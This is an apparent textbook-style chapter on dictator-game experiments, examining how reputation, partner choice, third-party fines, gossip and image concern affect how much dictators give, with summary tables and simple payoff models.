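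Even when sharing is possible, the players may not share. In a later model of mutual insurance, Gersbach notes that no insurance is always a possible outcome. If Ann expects Ben to keep everything on his turns, she does best to keep everything on hers. Gersbach also finds that full insurance is possible when the two incomes are strongly negatively correlated, so that one person has plenty when the other has little. Ann and Ben are an extreme example, since one always has the whole pie when the other has nothing.

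### The assumptions behind the claim

The claim about a dictator with a fixed role depends on five assumptions. Dropping any one of them can change the result.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The dictator wants only money for himself | He may give because he cares about the recipient, which he would also do in a single round, or because he cares how he looks |
| The recipient has no move | If she can see a division and cancel it, any division can last when δ is at least 1/2 |
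| Nobody else can reward or punish him | He gives if he expects a bad record to cost him more than the gifts |
| The roles are fixed | Sharing can last if gifts grow or if money matters less the more one has |
| Gifts don't change the size of later pies | He gives $2 today if this adds more than 2/δ dollars to his next pie |

This list leaves out a constant pie and a linear value of money because they matter only when roles change. A permanent dictator who wants only money keeps everything, even if each dollar he gave would become $3 for the recipient. He also keeps everything if his tenth dollar is worth very little to him, as long as it is worth something.

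The fourth assumption also requires that players know their roles when they choose. Andreozzi, Faillo and Saral point out that if players choose first and learn their roles afterwards, the dictator game becomes equivalent to a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to the group. Each player might have to pay his own gift or might receive the other's. In a single round, somebody who wants only money still gives nothing, because his own gift can only lose him money. But Andreozzi and colleagues suggest that people may give because they believe the other player would have done the same with the roles reversed.

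### Experiments with permanent dictators

If real dictators gave in order to build a reputation, repeating the game might make them more generous. Mostly it makes them less so.

Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017), in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, brought the same dictators to a laboratory in Magdeburg, Germany, three times, four weeks apart. They recruited new recipients each time and told the dictators so. A double-blind procedure kept even the experimenters from learning who had chosen what. In four of the games, both players started with 500 units of laboratory money, and the dictator could take up to 500 from the recipient. The 35 dictators who completed all three visits took an average of 301.8 units on the first visit, 425.4 on the second and 496.4 on the third. In four other games with the same starting amounts, they could only give, and they gave almost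 nothing from the first visit on.

The dictators could never build a reputation, so losing the chance to do so can't explain why they became greedier. Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest that people may give at first because they are unsure what the experimenter expects, and stop when they find that nobody rewards or punishes them. They also suggest moral licensing as a possible explanation, where people who have behaved well feel entitled to be selfish later. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The sample is also small, and all the dictators played the games in the same order.

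A larger group of economics students showed a similar decline. According to *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, they gave an average of 32.4% of €5 in October 2010 and 17.8% in May 2011. Brosig-Koch and colleagues note that these students were mostly strangers at the first session and had probably got to know one another by the second. Greater familiarity evidently didn't make them more generous, although a year of economics courses may also have affected how much they gave.

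Brosig-Koch and colleagues also review experiments that repeat the game within a single session. The broadest evidence is Christoph Engel's analysis of 129 papers, which found that dictators give less and split evenly less often when they play repeatedly. Not every experiment shows this decline. In one with 16 dictator games, the number of games a person had already played made no difference. When Bolton and colleagues replaced a single $10 game with ten $1 games against different recipients, the total that dictators gave did not differ significantly, so they concluded that dictators budget for the whole session. In the version of the ten games with six possible divisions, 13 of the 25 dictators gave different amounts to different recipients, although they knew nothing that could distinguish one recipient from another.

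These results fit the prediction that repetition alone won't make a dictator give more, but not the prediction that he gives nothing from the first round on. At least some people must therefore have non-strategic reasons to give.

### Experiments in which a gift can come back

Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013), in *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, let first-round recipients become dictators in a second round. Direct reciprocity (returning a favour to the person who did it) was as strong as generalised reciprocity (passing it on to somebody else). A first dictator who wants only money gains from this only if each extra dollar he gives brings him back more than a dollar. He gets nothing back if the second dictator passes the kindness on to a stranger.

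*Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) tests the theory of turn-taking more closely. In each round, chance gave one member of a pair extra money on top of a fixed income, and each could then send money to the other. The pair stayed together for another round with a probability of either 80% or 90%. At the end, the experimenters paid for only one round, drawn at random, so a good round couldn't make up for a bad one. This gave people who disliked risk a reason to even out their income between rounds.

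Average transfers were twice as high when the chance of continuing was 90% as when it was 80%. Simple generosity doesn't explain this, because the partner was equally in need in both cases. People who were more averse to risk sent more, as the theory predicts, since extra money loses its value faster for them. They also sent more to partners whose first transfer to them had been large. Unequal fixed incomes reduced sharing, although in theory they should have increased it for a wide range of preferences.

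Outside the laboratory, dictators and recipients may keep meeting after the experiment ends. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009) made use of this in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*. They mapped friendships among Harvard undergraduates and had them play dictator games online with partners they knew by name. Each dictator had 50 tokens to divide. A token was worth 10 cents to the dictator and 30 cents to the partner in one game, 20 cents to both in another, and 30 cents to the dictator and 10 cents to the partner in a third. Either both players later learned which decision had counted for payment, or neither did.

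When neither player would find out, dictators gave 52% more to friends than to strangers, so much of their generosity to friends didn't depend on getting anything back. When both would find out and giving increased the total, gifts to friends rose by a further 24% relative to strangers. Disclosure produced no such gain when giving reduced the total. We would expect this pattern if people treat gifts as favours that a friend will return, because two friends who trade favours make each other poorer if each gives up 30 cents for the other to receive 10. Disclosure also had a slight effect when a token was worth the same to both, which wouldn't happen if they valued every dollar equally and gave only to get favours back.

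Comparisons of gifts with and without disclosure need to use the same exchange rate, because tripling a gift can make giving attractive even when the dictator can get nothing back. In a one-shot, double-blind game run by Cox and Sadiraj, both players started with $10 and the experimenters tripled whatever the dictator sent. Nineteen of the 30 dictators sent something, and the average was $3.60.

Disclosure also raised gifts to distant acquaintances, and even gifts that reduced the total, so expected favours can't explain the whole increase. But Leider and colleagues found another sign that they explain part of it. Dictators responded more strongly to disclosure when they and the partner had more friends in common. In the experiment's model, a partner who fails to return a favour loses those shared friends as well as the dictator, so the dictator can safely do a larger favour.

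## When recipients can avoid a dictator or third parties can act

A permanent dictator who wants only money keeps everything because nobody else can change what he earns. If somebody who knows his record can change it, he may have a reason to give. The next recipient might refuse to play with him, or an outsider might fine or reward him. Experimenters have tried all three, and some increase giving much more than others.

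### Recipients who can decline to play

Zisis and colleagues gave recipients a single move, before the division. In their Anticipation Game, players kept the same role for 30 rounds and were paired at random in each round. The dictator had 10 units to divide and had to give at least 1. The first three rounds were ordinary dictator games, so every dictator had a record. From the fourth round on, the recipient saw the dictator's last three gifts and decided whether to play. If she declined, both earned nothing that round and his record did not change. If she accepted, he chose how much to give and she had to take it.

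The 292 participants were students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Some played an ordinary dictator game with the same minimum gift, and the others played one of three versions of the new game.

| Version | What recipients saw before deciding | Average gift | What most dictators gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | No decision to make | 2.2 | 1 or 2 |
| Anticipation Game | The last three gifts | 4.2 | 4 or 5 |
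| With refusals shown | The last three gifts and how often recipients had refused him | 4.2 | 4 or 5 |
| With records often hidden | The last three gifts, but only half the time | 3.5 | 3 or 4 |

Partner choice, which lets recipients decide before the division whether to play with a dictator, almost doubled the average gift. In the thirtieth round, when no later recipient would see what dictators gave, gifts fell back to the level of the ordinary dictator game. This suggests that dictators had given more in order to attract later recipients.

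Here the recipient can refuse to play with a dictator because of how he treated others, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game can refuse only a particular offer. As in the yes-no game, she answers before learning the division, but her answer can depend on the dictator's past behavior, even if they have never met. Once she agrees to play, she is as powerless as any other recipient. Her refusal can't improve the division she is about to receive, but the prospect of such refusals makes it costly for dictators to be stingy in earlier rounds.

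Suppose recipients look only at a dictator's last gift, accept him if it was at least 4 and refuse him otherwise. A dictator who gives 4 every time keeps 6 units per round. If he gives 1, he keeps 9 units today and nothing afterwards, because recipients refuse him and he can't improve his record without playing. In a game with no fixed end, giving 4 is at least as good if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9,

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. If the game has a known last round, he should give 4 until then and 1 at the end. In the second-to-last round, for example, giving 4 earns him 6 units now and 9 in the last round, whereas giving 1 earns him 9 now and nothing later.

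Hiding the record half the time weakens this incentive. If recipients always accept a dictator whose record they can't see, one who gives 1 every time still plays in half of the later rounds and earns an average of 4.5 units per later round. Giving 4 is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at least 2/3. The drop in the average gift from 4.2 to 3.5 is consistent with this weaker incentive.

Dictators also gave less when they knew the recipient hadn't seen their record. Concern about future acceptance explains this less well, because all gifts went into the record, and a dictator who cared only about being accepted later had the same reason to be generous to both kinds of recipient. Perhaps some dictators wanted to reward a recipient who had looked at their record and chosen to play with them anyway.

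### Why recipients have to be willing to lose money

If everyone cared only about money and knew that everyone else did too, the recipients' new power would be useless. In the last round, the dictator would give 1 whatever his record, and the recipient would accept because 1 is better than nothing. As in the ten-round ultimatum game, the same reasoning would then apply to every earlier round. Zisis and colleagues set the minimum gift at 1 to make this prediction clear, because with a minimum of 0, a recipient who expected nothing would not have cared whether she played.

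So dictators, like proposers in the repeated ultimatum game, need to think that recipients may refuse them even at a cost. In the basic version, recipients turned down 17% of the dictators they met, giving up at least 1 unit each time. Most of the benefit from a dictator's improved behaviour went to other recipients, because a session had about nine dictators and a recipient met each of them only about three times.

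These refusals also reduced the group's total earnings by about 1.7 units per round. With an average gift of 4.2 and an acceptance rate of 83%, recipients earned roughly 3.5 units per round, compared with 2.2 in the ordinary game. Dictators earned about 4.8 instead of 7.8.

Recipients always accepted dictators whose recent gifts averaged 5 or more, so they did not use their power to demand most of the money. Zisis and colleagues also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, and their first model produced many more gifts above 5 than the experiment did. The fit improved when they assumed that no recipient would demand more than half, and that a dictator's success depended partly on the chance of acceptance in the next round. André and Baumard criticised Nowak and colleagues for a limit similar to the one on recipients' demands, but here the limit matches what recipients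 did.

This is also a weak form of partner choice, because a recipient who turned down one dictator could not look for a better one and lost the round. If she could have switched to somebody more generous, she would have lost less by refusing, and dictators would have had to compete for her. Zisis and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower limit on what partner choice can achieve.

### When fairness spreads through a population

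The experiment lasted 30 rounds, and recipients judged the records for themselves. *Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study what happens over a much longer time and which ways of judging a dictator make fairness spread.

The model has a population of 50. In each round, two players are paired at random, and one of them, also chosen at random, is the dictator, who either splits the money evenly or keeps almost all of it. Every player has a good or a bad reputation. A player's strategy as dictator is to be fair to everybody, to nobody, only to recipients with a good reputation or only to those with a bad one. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own.

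After each division, an observer updates the dictator's reputation using a social norm that everybody shares. The new reputation depends on whether the division was fair, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the dictator was good or bad beforehand. This gives eight situations. A norm labels the dictator good or bad in each one, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible norms.

Under each of these norms, fewer than 34% of divisions were fair when everybody had to play, even though players swap roles and a good reputation can bring a player fair treatment as a recipient. The table helps to explain why. It shows what two kinds of player earn from being the dictator once and the recipient once, in a population of good players who share $10 evenly with other good players and give nothing to bad ones. The bad player keeps everything as dictator and never regains a good reputation.

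| | As dictator | As recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good player, everyone must play | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Bad player, everyone must play | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Good player, recipients refuse bad dictators half the time | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Bad player, recipients refuse bad dictators half the time | $5 | $0 | $5 |

When everyone has to play, players with a good reputation get back exactly what they gave up to earn it. Ann and Ben faced the same problem when they took turns dividing a fixed pie. When recipients can refuse to play, bad players lose half of the pies they would have kept, so good players end up with more than bad ones.

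Zhang and colleagues assumed that both players earn nothing when a recipient declines to play. When recipients refused bad dictators half the time, more than 55% of divisions were fair under sixteen of the norms. Under all sixteen, a good dictator who meets a good recipient stays good if he shares and becomes bad if he doesn't, and any dictator who gives a bad recipient almost nothing is good afterwards. Most players end up being fair only to good recipients under these norms.

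In another version, good dictators could walk away from bad recipients, and both players then received a small payment. Under ten norms, this produced more than 55% fair divisions, but perversely, most players were fair to bad recipients and unfair to good ones. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues examine closely, a good reputation is a disadvantage because good dictators sometimes leave a game for a tenth of the pie when they could have kept at least half. The population ends up full of players with bad reputations who share evenly with one another. Zhang and colleagues don't think anybody should encourage this.

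As recipients refuse bad dictators more often, the share of fair divisions rises until the refusal rate reaches about 60%, and then falls. If recipients refuse bad dictators 99% of the time, only about 50–60% of divisions are fair. A dictator whom nobody will play with can't earn back a good reputation, and other players give him almost nothing while his reputation is bad. The Anticipation Game had the same drawback, because a dictator's record stayed the same whenever a recipient refused him.

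The third shared rule is also questionable as a description of how people judge one another. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked three groups of 200 people in Japan to rate somebody who had been asked for help. In one story, Bob either agrees or refuses to take over a night shift for his colleague Alice. People thought well of Bob if he agreed, even if Alice was known for taking time off for selfish reasons. They thought badly of him if he refused a hard-working Alice, but rated him neither good nor bad if he refused the selfish Alice. A story about giving advice and a description of an economic game produced the same pattern.

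If a neutral rating leaves a person's reputation unchanged, giving a bad recipient nothing keeps a good dictator good and a bad dictator bad. None of the sixteen norms works this way. The ratings are therefore a reason to doubt that people would apply the norms, but they don't rule them out, because refusing a favour isn't quite the same as keeping money.

### Observers who can fine a dictator

Recipients can avoid a dictator only if the rules let them decline to play. If they can't, somebody else might punish the dictator for them. In an experiment described by Fehr and Fischbacher, the dictator started with 100 units and the recipient with none. An observer had 50 units and could spend them on fines after learning how much the dictator had given. Each unit the observer spent took three from the dictator.

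An observer who cared only about money would never pay to fine an allocator, but 55% of observers did so when the allocator gave less than 50 units. They imposed larger fines for smaller gifts. Between 70% and 80% of recipients expected observers to punish unfairly small gifts. A dislike of inequality could explain the fines, because observers had 50 units and allocators who gave small gifts kept more, but pure reciprocity could not, since the allocator hadn't done anything to the observer.

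The fines were still slightly too small to stop the allocator from gaining by giving less. On average, each extra 10 units he kept cost him about 8.4 units in fines. If he gave nothing, he finished with about 58 units, compared with about 50 if he gave half. The average gift was about a quarter of the money, much the same as in dictator games without an observer.

Observers in other experiments were no stricter. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, 51% of 170 participants fined a dictator who gave nothing, but 14% fined one who gave half. When participants could instead spend their money to compensate the recipient, 68–70% did so if the dictator had given 10% or less. Compensation doesn't change the dictator's earnings, so it gives him no reason to share.

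Experiments of this kind may also exaggerate how willing people are to punish. Observers usually must say in advance how they would respond to each possible gift. As *Do humans really punish altruistically* points out, only the size of the gift changes from one question to the next, so participants may infer that the experimenter expects them to fine people who give little. Willingness to punish also varies between societies. Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* found that villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji were substantially less willing to punish than students at Emory University in Atlanta, both as observers and as responders in the ultimatum game.

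Observers can affect gifts only if dictators expect fines. In *Third-party Punishment is more effective on Women*, Brañas-Garza and Ottone tested this in Milan by comparing 35 dictators who faced an observer with 35 who did not. Dictators had 20 tokens and could give up to 5 to a recipient who already had 10. An observer could spend one token to take two from the dictator. The average gift was 1.17 tokens with an observer and 0.94 without one, a difference that was not significant.

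Women gave significantly more when there was an observer (1.63 tokens instead of 0.66). Men gave somewhat less (0.62 instead of 1.09), but that change could easily be due to chance. The groups were small, with only 12 women in the game without an observer, so the difference between men and women needs a larger test before anybody relies on it.

### Fines that don't depend on what the dictator did

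Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, ran a much larger test online. Dictators either kept $20 or split it evenly, and in some versions an observer could then fine them $5 or $10. In the first experiment, with 950 participants, dictators were no more likely to share when there was an ordinary observer than when there was none, and they were less likely to share when they knew the observer would receive a bonus for fining them.

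One reason may be that the fines were too small. Even if a dictator who kept the money were sure to be fined $5, he would still have $15, compared with $10 if he shared. In a second experiment with repeated rounds, unpaid observers fined 51% of the dictators who kept everything and 8% of those who shared. Paid observers fined 72% and 23%, respectively. The table shows what a dictator would earn on average if these rates applied to a $10 fine.

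| | Keeps the $20 | Splits it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| No observer | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Unpaid observer | $14.90 | $9.20 |
| Paid observer | $12.80 | $7.70 |

Dictators always earn more by keeping the money than by sharing it. Unpaid observers reduce that advantage from $10 to $5.70 and paid observers reduce it to $5.10, yet dictators shared less when observers were paid. Alam and Rai suggest that dictators normally learn from a fine what other people consider right. If the observer earns money by imposing the fine, the dictator can't tell whether she objects to his behaviour or just wants the bonus, and he can't be confident that sharing will spare him a fine.

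In a third experiment, a computer program fined everybody who kept the money and nobody who shared, so dictators earned $10 either way. Sharing became more common over eight rounds, but dictators who believed their observer was paid still shared less. The bonus did less harm when the rules allowed fines only for dictators who kept everything.

Like proposers in the yes-no game, dictators have little reason to share if they expect the same treatment whatever they do. Recipients don't seem to foresee this. When Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose the conditions they would play under, 42.5% chose a paid observer, more than chose either an unpaid observer or no observer.

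### Gossip about dictators and proposers

A recipient who can't punish a dictator may be able to warn the next person who deals with him. *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2019) studied this with 240 students at a Dutch university, in groups of three. The first player divided 100 units with the second, under either dictator or ultimatum rules. The first player then played a trust game with the third. The third player could send the first any part of another 100 units, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the first player decided how much to send back.

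In half of the groups, everyone knew that the third player would learn the second player's opinion of the first before the trust game. The second player rated how trustworthy, friendly, considerate and generous the first had been. The third player saw these ratings but not the division.

Across both games, the average gift or offer was 53 units when ratings would be passed on and 43 when they would not. The effect of gossip did not differ significantly between dictators and proposers. Proposers offered more than dictators gave (52 and 45 units), but this difference was not significant either. The dictators were unusually generous even without gossip, giving about 41%, perhaps because they knew they were about to meet somebody else.

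A good rating could have been valuable to first players. They returned about 32% of the tripled money on average, so they gained about two units for each extra unit the third player sent. Giving 10 more units in the first game would have paid off if the better rating had led the third player to send five more. First players apparently gave more to earn a good rating, but the ratings had almost no relation to how much third players sent.

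This part of the evidence is thin because only 40 third players saw ratings. Each version of the experiment also had only 20 groups, and Wu and colleagues did not assign people to the versions at random. Puzzlingly, third players trusted former proposers more than former dictators when there was no gossip, but less when there was. Wu and colleagues suggest that gossip made proposers' generosity look calculated, but they did not test this.

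### Rewards from people who see the record

Ratings did not bring rewards in that experiment, but visible records of generosity have in others. Researchers call it indirect reciprocity when one person helps another and a third person rewards the helper. Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, measured how much of people's generosity comes from the hope of such rewards.

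In each of 80 rounds, the players were randomly paired, and one player in each pair was the donor. The donor could give up 6 points to give the recipient 15, and the recipient had no decision to make. The donor was therefore like a dictator with only two options, except that he would later be a recipient himself and the recipient gained more from his gift than he gave up. Each player had a record of how often he had helped in his last five turns as donor, which the other players could see during only half of the experiment. The table shows how often donors helped.

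| | Recipient's record visible | Recipient's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's record visible | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's record hidden | 37% | 32% |

Donors were about twice as likely to help when they could earn a reputation. Twenty of the 80 players never helped when their record was hidden but helped several times when it was visible. A visible record was valuable because even donors with hidden records, who had nothing to gain, were more likely to help strangers who had helped others.

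A record of helping was valuable enough to give a selfish player a reason to help, up to a point. Net of the cost of helping, a record of four helpful choices out of five was worth an average of 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect record and nothing for a record of never helping. Four was also the most common score among players with visible records, while zero was the most common among players with hidden ones. Donors helped less in the last two rounds, and most of the decline came from people who had been building their reputations.

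The system may be fragile because the people it depends on earn less than others. Players who cared a lot about their own record and ignored the recipient's record earned 23% more than the average in their session. Players who rewarded helpful recipients but paid little attention to their own record earned 31% less than average. If people copied the highest earners, fewer would soon be willing to reward a good reputation.

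### A recipient with a record of giving

In the helping game, players' records can affect decisions over many rounds. *Separating Reputation, Social Influence, and Identification Effects in a Dictator Game* (Servátka 2007) used a double-blind procedure in which dictators switched roles only once. Each dictator had $10, and the experimenter tripled whatever the dictator sent. The dictators then became recipients for a new group of dictators.

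Some of the new dictators learned how much their own recipient had given to somebody else. In an earlier experiment, Servátka had found that this information led dictators to reward generous recipients. But a dictator might also give more because the recipient seems less anonymous, or because he takes another person's gift as a guide to what is normal. The 2007 experiment separated these explanations by varying what dictators knew.

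| What the dictator knew | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Nothing about anybody | $1.70 |
| The day of the month on which the recipient was born | $2.03 |
| How much an unrelated dictator had given | $2.71 |
| How much this recipient had given | $3.03 |

Only the last of these averages differs significantly from the first. The gap between $2.71 and $3.03 is too small to mean much by itself, partly because four dictators in the third group gave away all $10. The clearer evidence is that dictators gave more to recipients who had given more. Those whose recipient had given nothing sent $2.14 on average, while the rest sent $3.26. In the third group, the gifts dictators made were not significantly related to the gifts they saw. Servátka concludes that rewarding the recipient mattered more than following an example.

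These recipients had no move, so a recipient's record can influence a dictator even when she can't reject his split. It works only on a dictator who cares about more than money, however, since he gets nothing back for rewarding her. She also earned the record in a different role, so a recipient who has never been a dictator or a donor has had no opportunity to earn one like it.

Such a record could lead the first dictators to give more if they knew about it in advance. Servátka estimates that for each extra dollar in a recipient's record, the next dictator gave about 70 cents more, which became $2.10 after tripling. A selfish player who expected this would give. Without the tripling, he would get back only about 70 cents for each dollar and would keep his money. The first dictators in the experiment had no such motive, because they received the instructions for the second part only after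 finishing the first.

### A boundary rather than a refutation

The claim that reputation can't discipline a dictator applies only to dictators whose earnings nobody else can affect. Each of these games drops at least one of the assumptions behind that claim, by giving the recipient a move, letting outsiders reward or punish, or letting players change roles. Their results, including the finding from Tilburg that dictators gave almost twice as much when recipients could see their records, therefore don't refute it. They would do so only if a record had the same effect on a selfish dictator when nobody could act on it.

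The last round of the Anticipation Game is the best test of the limits of reputation. Recipients had still looked at the dictators' records before agreeing to play. The only change was that no later recipient could refuse the dictators, and their gifts fell to the level of the ordinary dictator game. Some dictators still gave more than the minimum of 1, so they must have had other reasons to give.

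A stronger objection is that the claim, even if true, hardly ever matters, because people outside the laboratory can usually avoid somebody who treats others badly, or at least complain about him. This is a good reason not to use the dictator game as a model of everyday generosity, but it doesn't show that a bad record will usually hurt a dictator enough to change his behaviour. Fehr and Fischbacher's observers imposed fines that were slightly too small to do so, and the unpaid observers in Alam and Rai's first experiment made no difference to sharing.

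The gossip experiment is the hardest to classify. Players gave more when they knew that somebody would rate them, although the ratings did not affect how much others trusted them later. They may have wrongly expected a good rating to earn them money, in which case a selfish player would also have given more. Or they may have disliked the idea of a bad rating, which would be image concern.

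## Whether being seen makes dictators give more

Image concern needs only an audience, so unlike discipline, it could make a dictator give more even when nobody can change his earnings. Suppose a dictator would pay up to $2 to avoid looking mean, and giving $2 is enough. He gives $2 to a stranger he will never meet again if she will find out what he did, and nothing if she won't.

To test for image concern, experimenters have to change who knows about the gift without changing what anyone can do in response. The table shows how three simplified dictators would behave.

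| What he cares about besides money | Nobody will know | Others will know but can't respond | Others will know and can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps everything | Keeps everything | Gives if a bad record would cost him more |
| His image | Keeps everything | Gives | Gives |
| A fair division | Gives | Gives | Gives |

Only the dictator who cares about his image gives more simply because others will know.

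### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

In most dictator games the recipient never learns who the dictator was, but the experimenter does. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues tried to hide the dictator's identity from the experimenter too, using a double-blind procedure that Bolton and colleagues describe. Twelve dictators each received an envelope with ten $1 bills and ten slips of paper. Two more received envelopes with twenty slips and no money. In private, the dictators with money left ten items in the envelope, in any mix of bills and slips, and pocketed the rest. Everyone then put their envelopes in the same box, so the experimenters could count the gifts but not tell who had made them.

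Two thirds of the dictators in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment gave nothing, and fewer than 6% gave half. In Forsythe and colleagues' earlier $10 game, 21% gave nothing and 20% gave half. Hoffman and colleagues also ran a version without the envelopes that held only paper and without the paid student monitor. Gifts did not differ significantly between the two versions. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people's concern for others "may have an overwhelming social, what-do-others-know, component."

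Bolton and colleagues tested whether being seen makes dictators give more in an experiment with students at Penn State University. In the ordinary version, 27 dictators divided $10 by choosing one of six cards, and a monitor who saw the card paid them. Fifty-six percent gave nothing and 15% gave half. In the anonymous version, dictators put cash in unmarked boxes, dropped the boxes in a common bin and left without telling anyone how much they had kept. Their gifts did not differ significantly from those of the dictators the monitor observed.

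The two studies also described the decision differently, as the table shows.

| Game with $10 to divide | How the instructions described it | Could the experimenter tell who gave what? | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | Dividing money "provisionally allocated" to a pair | Yes | $2.33 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, sale | A seller sets a price that the buyer must pay | Yes | $2.67 |
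| Hoffman and colleagues, sale after a quiz | The same, but the seller earned the role | Yes | $1.25 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, double-blind with monitor | Putting money in an envelope | No | $0.92 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, double-blind without monitor | Putting money in an envelope | No | $1.05 |
| Bolton and colleagues, four versions combined | A game between players A and B | Yes in three versions, no in one | $1.35 |

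The quiz winners gave less than half as much as the sellers picked at random, although the experimenters could see what both groups did. So gifts can fall this far without extra secrecy. Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind games differed from their sales in both wording and secrecy, and either could have reduced the gifts. Bolton and colleagues favour the wording as the explanation. They suggest that dictators feel obliged to the other person when the instructions mention a shared sum or a seller who can charge any price, but not when they mention an envelope or a "game".

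Their own test was also limited. More than half of their dictators gave nothing even when the monitor could see them, so gifts could not fall much further, and the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown up. They accept that secrecy might matter if the game were described differently. But giving is unlikely to depend entirely on being seen by the experimenter, because a third of Hoffman and colleagues' dictators gave something when he couldn't see them. In Bolton and Zwick's earlier comparison, hiding proposers from the experimenter also had far less effect than removing the threat of punishment.

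### Paying to keep the recipient in the dark

Even under a double-blind procedure, a recipient who gets nothing knows that somebody decided to give her nothing. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, distinguishes anonymity, which hides who made a choice, from privacy, which hides that there was a choice. He points out that anonymity of this kind is rare outside the laboratory. Somebody with food to spare can often keep it in private, without the neighbours knowing that he could have shared it.

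In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested whether dictators value privacy by letting them pay a small fee to leave the game, in which case the recipient never learned about it. Suppose a dictator has $10 to divide and the fee is $1, so he gets $9 if he leaves. If he cared only about his own earnings, he would stay and keep the $10. If he also cared about the recipient's earnings, he would do better to stay and give her $1, which would still leave him with $9. Leaving makes sense only if he minds what she would learn, or dislikes having to make the choice.

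Some dictators did pay to leave. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) summarises a later experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, in which 61% of dictators shared in the standard game but only 23% did when they could opt out for a small fee. Apparently, many people who give in the standard game would rather not be asked.

One objection is that an experimenter who offers an exit may seem to be suggesting that people take it. Winking avoided this by changing only what recipients would be told and leaving dictators to work out how to keep their choice private. His 383 dictators worked online and divided $1 in steps of five cents. In the fully private version, recipients received any gift as an unexplained bonus on top of their fee for a survey. In a second version, recipients learned about the game only if the dictator gave nothing, and in a third, only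 if the dictator gave something.

| When the recipient learned about the game | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 19.3 cents | 49% | 5% |
| Never | 13.5 cents | 57% | 5% |
| Only if the dictator gave something | 18.3 cents | 57% | 1% |
| Only if the dictator gave nothing | 19.3 cents | 34% | 16% |

When only a gift of nothing would be revealed, a dictator could keep the game secret by giving five cents. Three times as many dictators gave exactly five cents as in the standard version, and significantly fewer gave nothing. Wanting the recipient to have five cents can't explain the change, because dictators could give her that amount in the standard version too.

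Privacy had much less effect on people who would otherwise have given more. When the recipient would never learn about the game, the average gift was about six cents lower and the share who gave nothing was eight percentage points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. So some people who keep everything will pay a little to hide it, but this doesn't show that most givers give because the recipient will know. Winking adds that even his private version was not fully private, since a researcher still recorded every choice. The stakes were also low, and people might not pay $1 out of $20 as readily as five cents out of $1.

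### Gifts that could be due to chance

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, worked out what image concern should do to the whole pattern of gifts. In their model, the dictator cares about his money, about fairness and about how fair other people think he is. If he gives a fraction *x* of the pie, his utility is

*F*(1 − *x*, *m*) + *tG*(*x* − ½).

The function *F* rises with the share the dictator keeps and with his image, *m*. The function *G* is highest at an even split, and *t* measures how much he cares about fairness. Other people can't see *t*, so they estimate it from his gift, and their estimate determines *m*.

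Andreoni and Bernheim add image to the model partly because a taste for fairness doesn't easily explain why so many people give exactly half. In experiments, 20–30% of dictators typically do so, and few give slightly less. Fehr and Schmidt's linear formula can produce gifts of exactly half, but a dictator gives less than half if small advantages bother him less per dollar than large ones. Even if his penalty for being ahead were the square of the gap in dollars, he would give only about $4.88 out of $10.

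Image concern can explain both facts. Dictators who care more about fairness give more, partly to distinguish themselves from those who care less. Giving more than half doesn't help them do this, because it is unfair in the other direction, and the most fair-minded people dislike that most. Everyone who would have liked to give more to stand out therefore gives exactly half. Suppose that a dictator who gives $4.90 instead of $5 no longer looks like one of these people. He keeps an extra ten cents but loses an image that is worth, say, $1 to him. If he is going to lose that image anyway, he may as well keep considerably more than $5.10.

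Suppose chance sometimes overrides the dictator's decision and gives the recipient $1, and nobody else can tell when this has happened. A dictator who chooses $1 himself then looks less selfish than he would otherwise. The model therefore predicts that as chance overrides decisions more often, more dictators will choose $1 and fewer will choose half.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 59 pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had $20 to divide. At the end, everybody in the room saw who the dictators were and how much their partners received. Each dictator made the decision with a 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% probability that chance would decide the split instead. Chance gave recipients either $0 or $20 in one group, and either $1 or $19 in the other. The high and low amounts were equally likely, so that dictators wouldn't feel they had to compensate recipients for an unfair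 lottery.

In the group where chance could give $1, the dictators made these choices when the decision was theirs:

| Gift out of $20 | Chance never decides | Chance decides 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |

With these choices and a 75% probability that chance decides, a recipient who gets $1 should think it about 76% likely that chance was responsible. If she gets nothing, she knows that the dictator chose it. Many dictators gave up a dollar to have this excuse. In the other group, where chance could give $0 but not $1, nobody gave $1, however likely chance was to decide, so dictators evidently wanted to give $1 only when it could hide who had made the choice.

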